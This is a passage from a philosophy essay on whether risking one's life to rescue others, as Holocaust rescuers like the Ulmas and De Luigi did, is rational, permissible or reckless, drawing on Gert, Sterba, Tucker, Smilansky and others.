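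Copp and Sobel make a similar point about animals. There are several natural ways to evaluate an animal, and they suspect Foot chose the one that best matched her existing views about human beings. If so, we cannot use the comparison with owls to show the policeman that his moral judgements are wrong. The comparison may still help to explain how other people's needs could give everyone reasons. But our confidence that the farm boy chose well does not come from a theory about living things, and we would probably keep it if the theory turned out to be false.

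### From refusing to rescuing

Quinn's argument applies to some bystanders as well as to recruits. Suppose a man learns that the police are coming for the family downstairs. He could warn the family at no risk to himself by knocking on their door, but he cannot be bothered. His inaction is shameful, and this counts against any theory on which he is not at fault because he does not care about the family.

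A couple in occupied Poland who turned a fugitive away because they were afraid for their children may have done nothing shameful. If so, a theory that permits their refusal does not permit anything disgraceful, so Quinn's argument gives us no reason for rejecting it, even if the theory also implies that hiding the man would have been irrational. In its original form, then, the argument supports refusing to take part in a crime and helping when it would be shameful not to, but it does not show that an optional rescue is rational.

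The farm boy's case discredits the self-interest theory, and nobody who has given up that theory can use it to call the De Luigis irrational. But other theories could support the same charge. Someone might hold that rational people never do anything shameful and otherwise look after themselves. On this theory, the farm boy was rational and an optional rescuer was not. Awkwardly, the theory also makes it irrational to give up a pleasant evening to drive a stranger to hospital when a taxi would have done nearly as well. Foot would reject it, because she thought that other people's needs gave us reasons alongside self-interest. But someone could accept that small optional kindnesses are rational and still think it irrational to take a one-in-five chance of death for a stranger.

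Defending the optional rescuer would require extending the argument. Foot's wording suggests how, because she says "so much the worse" for a theory that makes "a good action" look dubiously rational, as well as for one that permits bad actions. If De Luigi made a good decision when he took in the Stroms, then a theory that implies he should have refused must be wrong.

This extension is weaker than the original argument, because people can admire an act without thinking it was the right decision. They might admire the nerve of the woman who lets a man into the watched house and still wish she had sent him to the woods. By contrast, someone who judges an act shameful, all things considered, already thinks nobody should do it. So the extension works only where we approve of the rescuer's decision as well as her courage. Most people would probably approve of De Luigi's decision, since he had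 eight lives to save and a workable plan. They would be less sure about a couple who endangered four children for a small chance of saving one man.

The theory of natural goodness does not help much here. It distinguishes a defective will from a sound one, and the frightened couple in Poland may have had sound wills. It does at least avoid the conclusion that rescuers were defective because they were so unusual, since Foot's standard is not an average. As she told Voorhoeve, it is true that human beings have 32 teeth, although very few people have them all. Copp and Sobel add the example of a snail whose shell is much stronger than other snails' shells and no heavier. Nobody would call that a defect, and one might similarly think of an optional rescuer as having an exceptionally good will. But the rescuer's kindness may get her killed, while the snail's stronger shell has no disadvantage.

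## Whether reason permits rescue or requires it

If De Luigi had excellent reasons to take in the Stroms, then a neighbour in the same position had them too, and it is hard to see how the neighbour could have turned the Stroms away without being irrational. This is a problem for anyone who defends rescuers, because a stronger case for rescue makes it harder to explain how a frightened couple in occupied Poland could reasonably refuse to take someone in.

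### Urmson's soldier

Moral philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of duty. In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), J. O. Urmson imagined a squad of soldiers practising with live grenades. One of them drops a grenade, and another throws himself on it to protect the rest, and dies. According to Archer's *Heroic Supererogation*, Urmson thought that moral theorists had traditionally divided acts into duties, wrongs and matters of indifference, which left no place for the soldier's act. It was obviously neither wrong nor indifferent, and it was not a duty, because nobody could reasonably have demanded it or blamed him for staying where he was.

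Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, trace the puzzle to what they call the Most Reason Principle, which says that if you have most reason to do something, you are obligated to do it. The principle seems right in many cases. Suppose you own a drug that could save either one acquaintance or five other people. Most people think you have to save the five, apparently because that is better. But the soldier also did the better thing, so by the same principle he only did his duty. The matching principle about rationality implies that a couple who have most reason to hide a man act irrationally if they refuse.

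Either choice might be reasonable because the reasons for and against hiding him are equally strong. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz point out that an exact tie would be fragile. If the chance of discovery fell from 0.2 to 0.19, refusing would become irrational. Derek Parfit suggested that such reasons might be only roughly equal, in which case a small change need not break the tie. But roughly equal reasons do not favour rescue over refusal, so we cannot say that the rescuer made the better choice.

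James Dreier suggested instead that reasons of kindness can make an act better without ever making it a duty. This fits small favours, such as chasing a stranger's hat down a windy street. Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, objects that it does not fit Urmson's soldier, who would have had a duty to save his comrades if he could have done so without sacrifice. So it seems to be the sacrifice that makes his act optional. We need an account of how a sacrifice can do this without also making the act a bad idea.

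### Gert's two strengths

Joshua Gert offered such an account for rationality in *Brute Rationality* (2004). He distinguishes a reason's justifying strength, which is its power to make an otherwise irrational act permissible, from its requiring strength, which is its power to make it irrational not to do something. A reason can have a great deal of the first and little of the second. Suikkanen (2004), in *Normativity of Reasons*, a critical notice of the book, sets out Gert's main example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

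1. You could save forty children from starvation and disease by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone. It would be rational to risk your life for this, so the children's need is a strong enough reason to set against a risk of death.
2. You could also save forty children by giving $200 to charity. Keeping the money may be selfish, but most people would not call it irrational, so the same need does not seem to outweigh even the loss of $200.
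3. If the children's need had only one strength, it would have to be at least as strong a reason as the risk to your life, and no stronger than the loss of $200.
4. But the risk to your life is a much stronger reason than the loss of $200.
5. So the children's need has two strengths. It can justify a great sacrifice without requiring a small one.

Gert finds the same division in morality. A patient's consent can make surgery permissible, but it does not oblige the surgeon to operate. Morality mainly calls for justifying harm to other people. Gert thinks rationality calls for justifying harm to oneself, and that a benefit to anyone can justify it. On his principle, an act that risks significant harm to the agent is irrational unless it is likely to bring someone a benefit, or spare someone a harm, that is at least as important.

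This view makes it easy to defend the rescuer, who risks her life but may save someone else's. It also makes the neighbour who refuses rational, because the person he harms or fails to help is someone else.

Gert calls an act irrational if virtually everyone who knew all its important consequences would regard it as irrational. People regard an act as irrational when they can see nothing about it that could allow someone to sincerely advise doing it. Miller, in a review of *Brute Rationality*, objects that a sufficiently disturbed or depraved adviser could sincerely recommend anything, which would mean that no act is irrational. Gert therefore needs to say which advisers count. Rescue should count as rationally permitted under any sensible answer, since plenty of decent and sane people would have advised De Luigi to do what he did.

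### A woman and her neighbour

We can state Gert's idea as a test for a choice between two acts. An act is rationally permissible if the justifying strength of the reasons for it at least matches the requiring strength of the reasons against it. If only one of the two acts passes, that act is rationally required.

Suppose a woman who lives alone faces the same odds as the invented couple: hiding a man gives her a 0.2 chance of being killed and raises his chance of survival by 0.5. Suppose also that each percentage point of danger to her counts as one unit of both justifying and requiring strength, while each percentage point of benefit to him counts as one unit of justifying strength but only a tenth of a unit of requiring strength. All these numbers are invented. The table also covers a more dangerous rescue and a neighbour who could help the man just as much simply by knocking on his door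 to warn him.

| Situation | Reason to help (justifying / requiring) | Reason not to help (justifying / requiring) | Is helping rational? | Is not helping rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding him, 0.2 chance of discovery | 50 / 5 | 20 / 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding him, 0.4 chance of discovery | 35 / 3.5 | 40 / 40 | No | Yes |
| Knocking on his door | 50 / 5 | 1 / 1 | Yes | No |

In the first situation, the woman may hide him because 50 is more than 20, and someone else facing the same odds may refuse because 20 is more than 5. Neither verdict depends on a tie, so both would still hold if the danger changed slightly. At a 0.4 chance of discovery, hiding him becomes irrational because she would be risking more than he stood to gain. Someone who won't knock on the door is irrational, since his only reason is the trouble of climbing some stairs.

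The test gives a strange result if the woman has children at home. As Gert states the principle, only harm to the agent needs a justification, so the danger to her children would count against hiding the man only by making her unhappy. Gert could say that endangering them might be wrong without being irrational. But many parents would think the danger to their children was their best reason for refusing, and would not accept that ignoring it was only a moral mistake.

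### Whether one reason can have two strengths

The verdict on the neighbour who will not knock depends on the man's danger having some requiring strength. Gert's original principle gave altruistic reasons no requiring strength. Suikkanen objects that if someone could save a drowning person just by throwing a rope but ignored his pleas for help, we would suspect that something had gone wrong in her mind, and would not merely call her selfish. Gert replies that some altruistic reasons may have requiring strength, as long as it is much weaker than their justifying strength.

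This reply barely saves the theory, because it implies that requiring strength grows only very slowly with the number of lives. The danger to one man must be enough to require throwing a rope, while the danger to forty children must be too little to require giving up $200. The two cases seem more likely to differ in some other way. The drowning man is the only person asking for the rope, whereas the forty children are among hundreds of millions who need money.

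Suikkanen develops this thought into an explanation in which each reason has only one strength. If people had to put every child in need ahead of their own plans, they would hardly have lives of their own, and they have a strong reason to avoid that. This reason can justify buying a bottle of wine even when the wine itself matters very little. Hiding someone for two years can also take over a household's life, so the same reason could help justify refusing. But if reasons have only one strength, a reason strong enough to make refusal reasonable must at least match the reason to rescue. This brings back the tie, and it is again unclear why rescue is the better choice.

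Tenenbaum (2007), in *Brute Requirements*, objects that Gert does not independently justify the claim that one reason can have such different strengths. He thinks it is easier to see why it might be rational to limit the claims that other people's projects make on our own. He also rejects the comparison with morality. Gert takes morality to be almost entirely about duties to others, which explains why one's own interests never create moral requirements, but nothing similar is true of reasons in general. This seems right, and it leaves Gert relying on his examples. He can reply that the two strengths at least explain how rescue and refusal can both be reasonable over a wide range of dangers. Other philosophers reject the distinction altogether. Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues that it is "not in good standing".

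Even if Gert is right, his test does not help the woman at the door decide what to do, because it permits her either to hide the man or to refuse. Suikkanen raises this as a general objection, since we mostly want reasons in order to choose among the things we are allowed to do.

Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz supply the missing third role for reasons, which is to favour an act, or make it the better choice. They discuss morality, but we can add the same role to Gert's theory. The man's danger could then favour hiding him with a weight of 50, against a weight of 20 for refusing, and refusing could still be permissible. We could then say that the rescuer chose better than her neighbour and that neither was irrational.

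Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz also discuss a case from Joe Horton that shows how a danger to yourself can do more to justify an act than to favour it. You can save one child or two from a collapsing building, and in either case it will crush your arms. You may save neither, but it would be wrong to save only one, even though saving one is no worse than saving none. The threat to your arms justifies staying out of the building, but not leaving the second child, because saving both does your arms no further harm. Similarly, a woman who is free to refuse to hide anyone might not be free to take in one of two sisters and send the other away, if hiding both would be no more dangerous.

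They doubt, however, that something can be a reason if it justifies an act without favouring it. The fact that a kidney is yours helps to show that you may keep it, but does not make keeping it a better idea. They therefore suggest that such justifications come from people's rights over themselves. This explains well why nobody could demand that a couple risk their lives, but it explains less well why refusing was rational, because people have a right to do many foolish things.

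### Moral rationalism

Moral rationalists hold that people have decisive reason to do whatever morality requires. The neighbour who would not knock had a duty to do so, and moral rationalists conclude that he acted both wrongly and against the balance of reasons. Gert disagrees, because he thinks that most immoral acts are rational, including that of an informer who safely collects his reward.

Gert argues that if the informer was irrational, something went wrong in his mental functioning, which we usually think makes people less responsible for what they do. Suikkanen replies that "irrational" has two senses. People who cannot make themselves act on their own judgements may be less responsible. But someone can also judge badly which reasons are strongest, and we hold people responsible for that, just as we do for stupid bets. Tenenbaum adds that a man who drives recklessly for no good reason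 could count as irrational on Gert's own view, since he endangers himself, but he is still fully to blame if he injures someone. So moral rationalists can call the informer irrational without excusing him.

Suikkanen also finds it odd to tell people that an act is wrong but rational, as if we were condemning and recommending it at once. Gert has a better answer to this objection, which is that calling an act rational need not mean recommending it. When we call the rescuer rational, we may only be rejecting the accusation that she was irrational.

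If the couple in Poland went beyond their duty by hiding the man, moral rationalism does not imply that they had decisive reason to do it. It does imply that refusing would not have been wrong if they had good enough reason to refuse, all things considered, because on this view morality never requires what one lacks decisive reason to do. A moral rationalist therefore cannot say that a bystander failed in his duty but acted reasonably given the danger.

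Gert can say this, and sometimes it seems right. Urmson described a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-stricken city when most doctors would flee. Staying is heroic, but also his duty. A moral rationalist has to hold that a doctor who fled had decisive reason to stay, even if staying would probably have killed him. Many people would call the doctor who fled a coward without being sure that he was unreasonable.

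### Sterba's compromise

In *Responses to Lippert-Rasmussen and Ottonelli*, Sterba (2013) summarises his argument for a form of moral rationalism. The egoist gives weight only to his own interests, and the pure altruist only to those of others. Neither can argue for this without assuming what the other denies. To avoid begging the question, they should begin by giving some weight to both self-interested and altruistic reasons. Giving either sort exclusive priority at the next step would beg the question again, so only a compromise remains. Sterba identifies morality with a compromise that gives important reasons of either sort priority over trivial reasons of the other.

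In *Replies to Stephen Darwall, Richard Miller, David Cummiskey and Joshua Gert*, Sterba illustrates begging the question with three thieves dividing seven pearls. One keeps three and gives the others two each. He says he gets more because he is the leader, and that he is the leader because he has more pearls.

On Sterba's view, the neighbour who will not climb the stairs is irrational, because he puts a trivial interest of his own ahead of someone else's life. The compromise is less helpful when a couple must risk their lives to save a man's. The reasons on both sides are then as important as reasons can be, and many ways of weighing them would fit the rule about important and trivial reasons.

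Sterba also applies the argument to Sidgwick, who could not settle the conflict between one's own happiness and everyone's. Sterba thinks Sidgwick set up the conflict wrongly, because a principle that counts everyone equally includes the agent and so is already a compromise between self and others. A further compromise with egoism would count the agent's interests twice.

Critics have asked why we should give weight to both egoistic and altruistic reasons merely to avoid begging the question. A racist might demand the same treatment for his reasons. Sterba answers that racist reasons depend on question-begging claims about human differences, whereas the egoist and the altruist are in similar positions. The distinction is fair, but it requires us to decide which reasons deserve consideration before the argument can start. Our grounds for including a stranger's danger among them are then the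 ones Nagel and others tried to give, not a rule about fair argument.

Gert replied in 2014 that begging the question is reasonable against some unreasonable positions. He also thought that Sterba had left out the possibility of accepting that other people's needs are real reasons that can justify sacrifices, while denying that they require the sacrifices morality sometimes demands. Sterba has shown at most that morality is rationally preferable to extreme egoism and to one particular kind of altruism.

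Sterba answered that Gert's view permits everything except a few crazy acts, and that most people would not regard this as a solution to conflicts of interest. This does not weaken Gert's position as a defence of rescuers, because the defence only has to show that they were not irrational. Sterba's objection is stronger in the case of bystanders who could have helped easily, because Quinn's argument counts against any theory on which they are not at fault.

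### Better than reason requires

Benn and Bales argue in *The Rationally Supererogatory* that some acts go beyond rational duty, just as some go beyond moral duty. On their account, the rationally best act need not be rationally required, because different standards can favour different acts.

One could apply this to rescue in opposite ways. If all the reasons together favour hiding the man, but the couple's own interests favour refusing, then hiding him could be the rationally best act without being required. But we already weighed the couple's interests in deciding that hiding him was best, so we need some explanation of why they should count again when we ask what is required.

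The idea works better if "rationally best" means best for the couple's own aims. Suppose they give the man's life a weight of 0.6, so that turning him away would serve their aims better, while morality favours taking him in. This conflict could explain why reason does not require them to turn him away. That would defend rescuers who were irrational under the aim-based theory, but it has the odd result that turning him away would be doing more than reason requires.

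Elizabeth Harman (2026) argues in *Heroes and Jerks* that one sometimes morally should do something that morality does not require. Sometimes one should be a hero for moral reasons, though one does not have to be, and sometimes one should not be a jerk, though being one would not be wrong. Many people think instead that if an act is optional, there is no further truth about whether one should do it, even if it is better than the alternatives.

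This answers the question that Gert's test left open for the woman at the door. Perhaps she should hide the man, even though she would do nothing wrong by refusing. It also lets us criticize some bystanders more exactly. A householder who was too frightened to hide anyone, and had no duty to, could still have refused kindly and handed over some bread. If he swore at the man and shut the door in his face, he did something he should not have done.

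Harman's claim is about morality and may not carry over to rationality. If the householder should have helped, all things considered, it seems odd to say he made no mistake in refusing. But people commonly distinguish good advice from a requirement. We can tell a friend that she should take a job without thinking she would be irrational to turn it down. The distinction is less plausible when the reasons for one choice are overwhelmingly stronger, and perhaps reason then requires that choice.

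### Whether duty grows with virtue

Many rescuers would have denied that their actions were optional. John Weidner, who worked for the Dutch resistance and helped Jews escape, did not think he had done anything extraordinarily good: "I did my duty. That is all." Archer notes that some philosophers accept such claims and conclude that everyone has these duties, while others think the heroes are mistaken.

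Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, thinks that the heroes and the rest of us can both be right, because morality demands more of people the better they are. Arridge begins with Otto Springer, who saved more than a hundred Jews before the Nazis sent him to a concentration camp, and who said later, "I felt I had to do it." The argument has four premises:

1. A rescue is optional when the rescuer's reasons to protect her own good are strong enough to stop the moral reasons from making it a duty.
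2. The strength of her reasons to protect some part of her own good depends partly on how much she cares about it.
3. A selfless person cares less about her own good when there are strong moral reasons to give it up.
4. Selflessness is a virtue.

A selfless person therefore has weaker reasons to refuse, so morality can require her to attempt a rescue that would be optional for a more selfish person in the same situation.

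The second premise is plausible in ordinary cases. If you come to care less about climbing mountains, you have less reason to take a holiday in Snowdonia. The premise is harder to believe when what you care less about is your own life. In the table, the woman's danger gives her a reason of strength 20 to refuse, and the man's danger has a requiring strength of 5. Hiding him would become her duty only if selflessness reduced her reason by more than three-quarters. Arridge points out that the second premise claims only that caring makes some difference, but a small difference would not turn such a dangerous rescue into a duty. And if the police shot her, she would lose the same remaining years as her neighbour would, however little she had cared about them.

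The view may also seem to reward selfishness, since a bystander who cares intensely about his own comfort has fewer duties. Arridge replies that caring about something can strengthen a reason only so far, so even a very selfish man has some duties to others. His selfishness is also ugly, whether or not he is to blame for refusing. Arridge accepts that a selfless person who failed to help would be blameworthy, but thinks that hardly anyone would be in a position to blame him, because people who would also have refused to help would be hypocrites to blame him.

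Arridge admits a more troubling consequence. Where a society teaches women to care less than men about their own interests, women will have weaker reasons to protect themselves and therefore heavier duties. Arridge regards this as an injustice that the theory brings to light, but one could equally take it as evidence against the second premise. A girl who grows up believing that her life matters less than her brother's seems to have as much reason to save her life as he has to save his, but to have learned to overlook it. Springer's virtue was nothing like that, but he too had as much reason as anyone to stay out of a concentration camp. If so, his feeling that he had to help did not show that his reasons to refuse were weaker than his neighbours'.

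## When risking one's life is a mistake

A defence of rescue should not imply that every sacrifice for another person is reasonable. Letting a man into a house that the police are watching is a mistake because it cannot save him. Other sacrifices achieve their purpose but still seem foolish, because the loss is far greater than the gain or falls on the wrong people.

### A grenade and a mild burn

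Tucker (2021), in *Too far beyond the call of duty*, compares two soldiers. An enemy grenade is about to kill five of Liv's comrades, and she can save them only by jumping on it and dying. Bernie is in the same position, except that his grenade will only give one comrade a mild burn. Most people would admire Liv if she jumped and would not blame her if she did not. If Bernie jumped, they would think he had thrown his life away.

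Surprisingly, the standard account of supererogation, which Douglas Portmore has worked out in detail, implies that Bernie would do nothing morally wrong. On this account, other people's interests give us moral reasons, but our own do not. Our own interests have justifying strength, so they can release us from a duty to help, but they have no requiring strength, so they can never make helping wrong.

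Tucker illustrates this with invented numbers. Liv's reason to jump, which is to save five lives, has a justifying strength of 500 and a requiring strength of 500. Her reason to stay put, which is to save her own life, has a justifying strength of 1,000 and a requiring strength of 0. She may jump because 500 is more than 0, and she may stay because 1,000 is more than 500. The burn gives Bernie a reason to jump with a strength of only 1, but 1 is also more than 0, so he may jump too.

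Defenders of the account can reply that Bernie's jump is irrational but not morally wrong. Tucker thinks this reply is hard for moral rationalists such as Portmore to maintain. These rationalists say that Liv has no duty to jump because reason does not require her to, and morality cannot require what reason does not. Tucker asks why morality should then be able to permit what reason forbids. If it cannot, Bernie's jump is morally wrong as well as irrational.

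Moral rationalists often defend their view by appealing to blame:

1. If an act is wrong, people are to blame for doing it freely and knowingly.
2. People are to blame for an act only if they had decisive reason not to do it.
3. So if an act is wrong, there is decisive reason not to do it.

Tucker builds a parallel argument. If morality permits an act, people are blameless for doing it freely and knowingly. They are blameless only if reason also permits the act. So morality permits only what reason permits. Tucker admits that the second premise is not very plausible, but thinks step 2 of the original argument is no better, because it rests on confusing moral blame with the criticism we make of unreasonable people. Tucker rejects both arguments and concludes that defenders of the standard account must either give up moral rationalism or accept that Bernie has a moral duty to stay safe.

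The parallel seems less exact than Tucker suggests. "I had good enough reason to do it" is at least the right kind of answer to someone who blames you. But if a man foolishly gambles away money that only he will miss, few people would infer that he is morally to blame. So a moral rationalist could probably keep the original argument and reject the parallel one.

Both sides agree that Bernie's jump would be irrational, which matters more for a defence of rescue than whether it would also be immoral. On Gert's test, the burn is much too slight to justify a death. On the aim-based theory, the jump is irrational only if Bernie cares more about his own life than about sparing his comrade the burn, as he presumably does.

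Tucker's own remedy is to give self-interest a little moral requiring strength, say a hundredth of its justifying strength. Bernie's and Liv's lives then each count 10 against jumping. That outweighs the burn in Bernie's case, but the five lives in Liv's case easily outweigh it.

Tucker argues that the jump is wrong because of its effect on Bernie's welfare, rather than for some other reason, such as a duty to develop his talents. Suppose the grenade would only paralyse Bernie from the waist down, and his one great talent is composing music, which he could still do. Jumping to prevent a mild burn would still be foolish. As the injury gets smaller, the objection to jumping weakens and eventually disappears, which suggests that it depends on his welfare.

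### Smilansky's puzzle

Bernie's comrade had very little at stake. Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, argues that it may also be a mistake for a person with a good life ahead of her to die saving one stranger whom she has no duty to save.

Smilansky starts with two cases. In one, somebody runs into a burning house to save the family's hamster. In the other, two men and a woman die saving a hateful bully, who used to be violent but is no longer dangerous. Smilansky thinks that all of these people made a mistake, and that it would still have been a mistake if only one person had died for the bully. The argument then runs roughly like this:

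1. Dying for the bully is a mistake because the world loses a much better person than the one it keeps.
2. A woman who gives her life for a stranger becomes, by doing so, a person of rare moral worth.
3. The stranger is probably a person of ordinary worth.
4. So the world again loses a better person than the one it keeps.
5. So her sacrifice is probably a mistake too.

The more we admire a rescuer, the worse a mistake it looks for her to risk her life. Smilansky uses "worth" mainly to mean that the world is better for having such people in it, whether or not their own lives go better. A repentant mafioso who tells the police everything, knowing that he will probably die for it, may be an exception because he has so much to make up for.

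The argument has an even odder consequence for people who are already heroes. Suppose a woman once risked her life to save a drowning child. She is still a hero, so the world would lose a great deal if she died. If she sees a second child drowning, she should apparently not attempt a rescue. Smilansky admits that this at first sounds like a refutation of the argument, but he defends it. Such advice would have been strange for someone hiding a fugitive, because each week she risked her life would have given her a stronger reason to protect it.

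Many people will object that heroes do not calculate, and certainly do not include their own heroism in the sum. Smilansky replies that if we stop asking what a sacrifice gains and loses, we can no longer say what is wrong with dying for a hamster. We might even admire a sacrifice more because the beneficiary was so unworthy of it. This seems a good reply, because we can ask whether it was a good idea for a woman to jump into the sea even if she calculated nothing before she jumped.

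Smilansky gives a similar answer to people who say that the hero makes a gift of her life, so her own worth no longer counts. If that were enough, dying for the bully would be fine too. Others might say that heroes inspire people to do good. Smilansky doubts that the effect is large and finds it repellent to think that a rise in charitable donations could decide whether someone's death was worthwhile.

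A better objection to the argument is that step 4 makes the wrong comparison. We should compare what happens if the woman jumps with what would have happened if she had not. Smilansky assumes that most of her special worth comes from the act itself, and that if she stopped short she would be worth much less. Suppose an ordinary person has a worth of 1 and a hero a worth of 3. If she stays on the beach, she survives and the stranger drowns. If she drowns saving him, he survives. Either way, the survivor has a worth of 1. Staying on the beach could not have saved a hero's life, because she would not have become a hero.

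If she has a good chance of surviving, the rescue has the higher expected value by the same arithmetic. With a 0.2 chance of death, she has a 0.8 chance of living on as a hero, so her expected worth is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 instead of 1. Smilansky treats taking a great risk the same as dying, but the difference matters here because most people who hid fugitives risked death and did not accept it as certain. It would still be bizarre to hide someone in order to increase the number of heroes.

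This objection does not help with the woman who is already a hero. If she stays on the beach, the survivor has a worth of 3, compared with 1 if she drowns. The same problem arises for a first rescue if much of the woman's worth lay in her character before she acted.

To answer the puzzle about repeat heroes, we have to deny that people's claims to be saved vary with their moral merit. The second child has as much to lose as the first, and her claim to help is just as strong even if the only swimmer on the beach has a medal. Nobody thinks that De Luigi should have looked into the Stroms' characters before letting them in. If one of them had turned out to be selfish and ungrateful, hiding him would still not have been a mistake.

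Smilansky replies that equal worth cannot explain why it is a mistake to die for the bully. Perhaps wicked people lose part of their claim to be saved, while everyone above some minimum of decency has the same claim. Smilansky considers such a threshold and thinks it still neglects the loss of an exceptional person. But that loss counts against the rescue only if a better person's survival matters more, which those who raise the objection deny. It is also less certain that dying for the bully is a mistake than that dying for the hamster is, since the bully has as much life to lose as anyone.

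Smilansky argues that merit does matter by appealing to what we would hope for. If a hero had drowned while saving one of several people, and we did not yet know which one had been saved, we would hope it was an ordinary person and not an unrepentant mafioso. We might be happiest if it was someone who had once been a hero too. If we knew only that either the hero or an ordinary person had drowned, Smilansky thinks we would hope that the hero had survived.

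We might have these hopes simply because heroes deserve to live, without thinking that they should have stayed on the beach. Smilansky accepts that hope is an imperfect guide to action. We may hope that a poor person wins the lottery instead of a billionaire, but this does not entitle us to rig the draw.

The idea that claims can vary in strength has some independent support. Eskens, in *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, argues that when a rescue fails, we may sometimes give the rescuer a better chance of being saved than the person who was in danger first. This is plausible, but fairness between the two could explain it, since the rescuer is in danger because she tried to save the other person. In that case, it would not follow that a hero has a stronger claim than a child she has never met, or that she must put her own claim first.

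### Children in the house

Smilansky assumes that the hero's life is "for her to give", and so sets aside cases such as a single parent with five young children. Many rescuers did have children at home. Yad Vashem's *Jozef and Wiktoria Ulma* describes a farming couple in Markowa, in south-eastern Poland, who had six. In autumn 1942, while people were hunting for Jews throughout the area, the couple took in a family named Szall and two sisters, Golda and Layka Goldman. On the night of 23–24 March 1944, German police shot the Jews, then Józef and Wiktoria, who was pregnant, and then the children, who were between eighteen months and eight years old. According to POLIN Museum's *73rd Anniversary of the Crimes Committed in Markowa*, the officer in charge decided to kill the children only at the end of the operation.

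The Ulmas could not have known that he would decide this, but in occupied Poland they had to consider the danger. In the worked example, the chance of discovery is 0.2. If the police would also kill two children, the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 lives. The man gains no more than before, so the couple must now give his life a weight above 1.6 instead of above 0.8.

Even parents who valued a stranger's life as highly as their own and their children's would therefore do better to refuse. Most parents value their children's lives more than strangers', and many philosophers think they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of a parent who is permitted to save her own child instead of two others. The table includes a case in which each child counts twice as much as an adult in the house. Every case in the table assumes that hiding more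 people does not increase the danger.

| Household | People in hiding | Expected loss | Expected gain | Weight each fugitive's life must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Couple and two children | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Couple and two children, each child counting double | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Couple and six children | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Couple and six children | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

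The last row shows that a large household can still save more lives than it risks if it hides several people, as the Ulmas did. But many people will feel that something is wrong with risking the children even then.

Suppose two adult lodgers live in the house instead of the children, and the expected loss is again 0.8. If the couple tell the lodgers about the plan and they agree to it, there is little reason to object on their behalf. If the couple hide the man without telling them, they risk the lives of two people who never agreed to it, which seems wrong even if the rescue saves more lives on average. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

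Young children, like the lodgers whom nobody told, have not agreed to the danger, but asking them would not help, because a child of six cannot weigh the risk of being shot. Yad Vashem's *The Face of the Other* describes a Belgian who telephoned his wife before they agreed to take in two Jewish girls alongside their own two children. His wife could accept the danger to herself, but neither parent could get that kind of agreement from the children.

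An adult can also agree to a risk after someone else has taken it for them. Maria List, a farmer's wife in central Germany, let in a Jewish acquaintance named Ferdinand Strauss in November 1941 while her husband Heinrich was working in the fields. Four months later, a worker who had quarrelled with Heinrich denounced them. Strauss escaped to Switzerland, but Heinrich died in Dachau. Fripp, in *Can doing nothing be justified?*, writes that Maria "effectively traded her husband's life for that of a stranger". This seems unfair, because she took a risk rather than making a trade, and when Heinrich came in from the fields he joined her in hiding Strauss and kept doing so for four months.

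Children cannot consent to risk, but their parents may still expose them to some danger for the sake of strangers. A doctor who treats infectious patients brings some danger home to her baby, and hardly anyone thinks she has to resign. One rough test is whether the parents could justify the risk to the child later. A grown daughter could probably accept that her parents had put her in slight danger to save a man the police would otherwise have killed. If the risk to her had been one in five, she might reasonably ask what gave them the right to take it.

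Parents also have a particular responsibility for their own children. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with a carer whose promise to keep one child safe may outweigh the duty to save strangers. The UMass Boston notes on Jones distinguish bystanders who were justified in not helping, because they had stronger obligations to their families, from those who merely had an excuse, such as not knowing how to get false papers. If Jones is right, a father who turned away a fugitive to protect his children may have been justified, not merely excused.

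This supports parents who refused, but does not show that those who agreed did wrong. A fugitive may have a baby with her, and the householder's duty to his own children does not make her baby matter less. It seems that parents need either much better odds than a childless couple or many more lives to save to justify the risk, and that even then they may be doing their children an injustice that the good result does not fully make up for.

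Rescuers do not seem to have had unusually few family ties. *Roots of Moral Courage* (Izen, 2011), a student's review of the research, reports that the Oliners found no difference between rescuers and non-rescuers in how often they lived with children under ten. Stephanie Fagin-Jones and Elizabeth Midlarsky found that rescuers were more likely than non-rescuers to have lived with a spouse and child. But neither study could include families like the Ulmas, who were killed, and we cannot judge whether parents were right to take the risk from how many of them took it.

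### What makes a rescue reckless

Bernie is reckless because preventing a mild burn is not worth a life, however certain he is of preventing it. Other people are reckless because the odds are bad. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a swimmer who would have a one in five chance of surviving if he went in after a drowning child, and a one in ten chance of saving her. The magazine says only that he has a good excuse for staying out. But going in would lose 0.8 of a life on average and save at most 0.1, so he would have to value the child's life at least eight times as much as his own to justify it. Going in would be brave, but it would be a mistake for almost anyone.

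The alternatives matter as much as the odds. In the worked example, the man has only a 0.1 chance of surviving if the couple turn him away. Suppose instead that they could send him to a convent, where his chance of surviving would be 0.5. Hiding him at home, where his chance is 0.6, would then add only 0.1. To justify an expected loss of 0.4 lives, they would have to give his life a weight of more than 4, or more than 8 with two children in the house. The nuns would be in danger too, but they could decide for themselves whether to accept it. A couple who still kept the man at home would be reckless, although the same couple might be reasonable if they had nowhere to send him.

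A rescue is not reckless just because it ends badly. A neighbour of the Ulmas recalled that the Jews on the farm "never hid in particular", because they were busy helping with the work. Hiding them more carefully from the neighbours might have made no difference, because the person who probably betrayed them was a policeman who knew where they were. He had earlier helped the Szalls for money and did not want to return their belongings. Nobody can now say how likely discovery seemed to the Ulmas in 1942.

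The people in hiding also bear much of the danger. Yehuda Erlich, whom Jan and Maria Wiglusz were hiding a few miles away, described the panic among local families sheltering Jews when they heard about the Ulmas. The next morning, people found the bodies of 24 Jews in the fields. According to Erlich, the peasants who had hidden them for twenty months had murdered them. The Wigluszes and some others went on sheltering people.

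Fear does not excuse those murders, but they show that taking someone in can endanger him if his hosts become frightened, especially once he knows enough to incriminate them. A couple deciding whether to take someone in therefore need to ask whether they could keep hiding him after a neighbour had been shot for doing the same thing. If they doubt it, and he has a fair chance of finding help elsewhere, it may be better for him if they give him some food and tell him where he can find that help.
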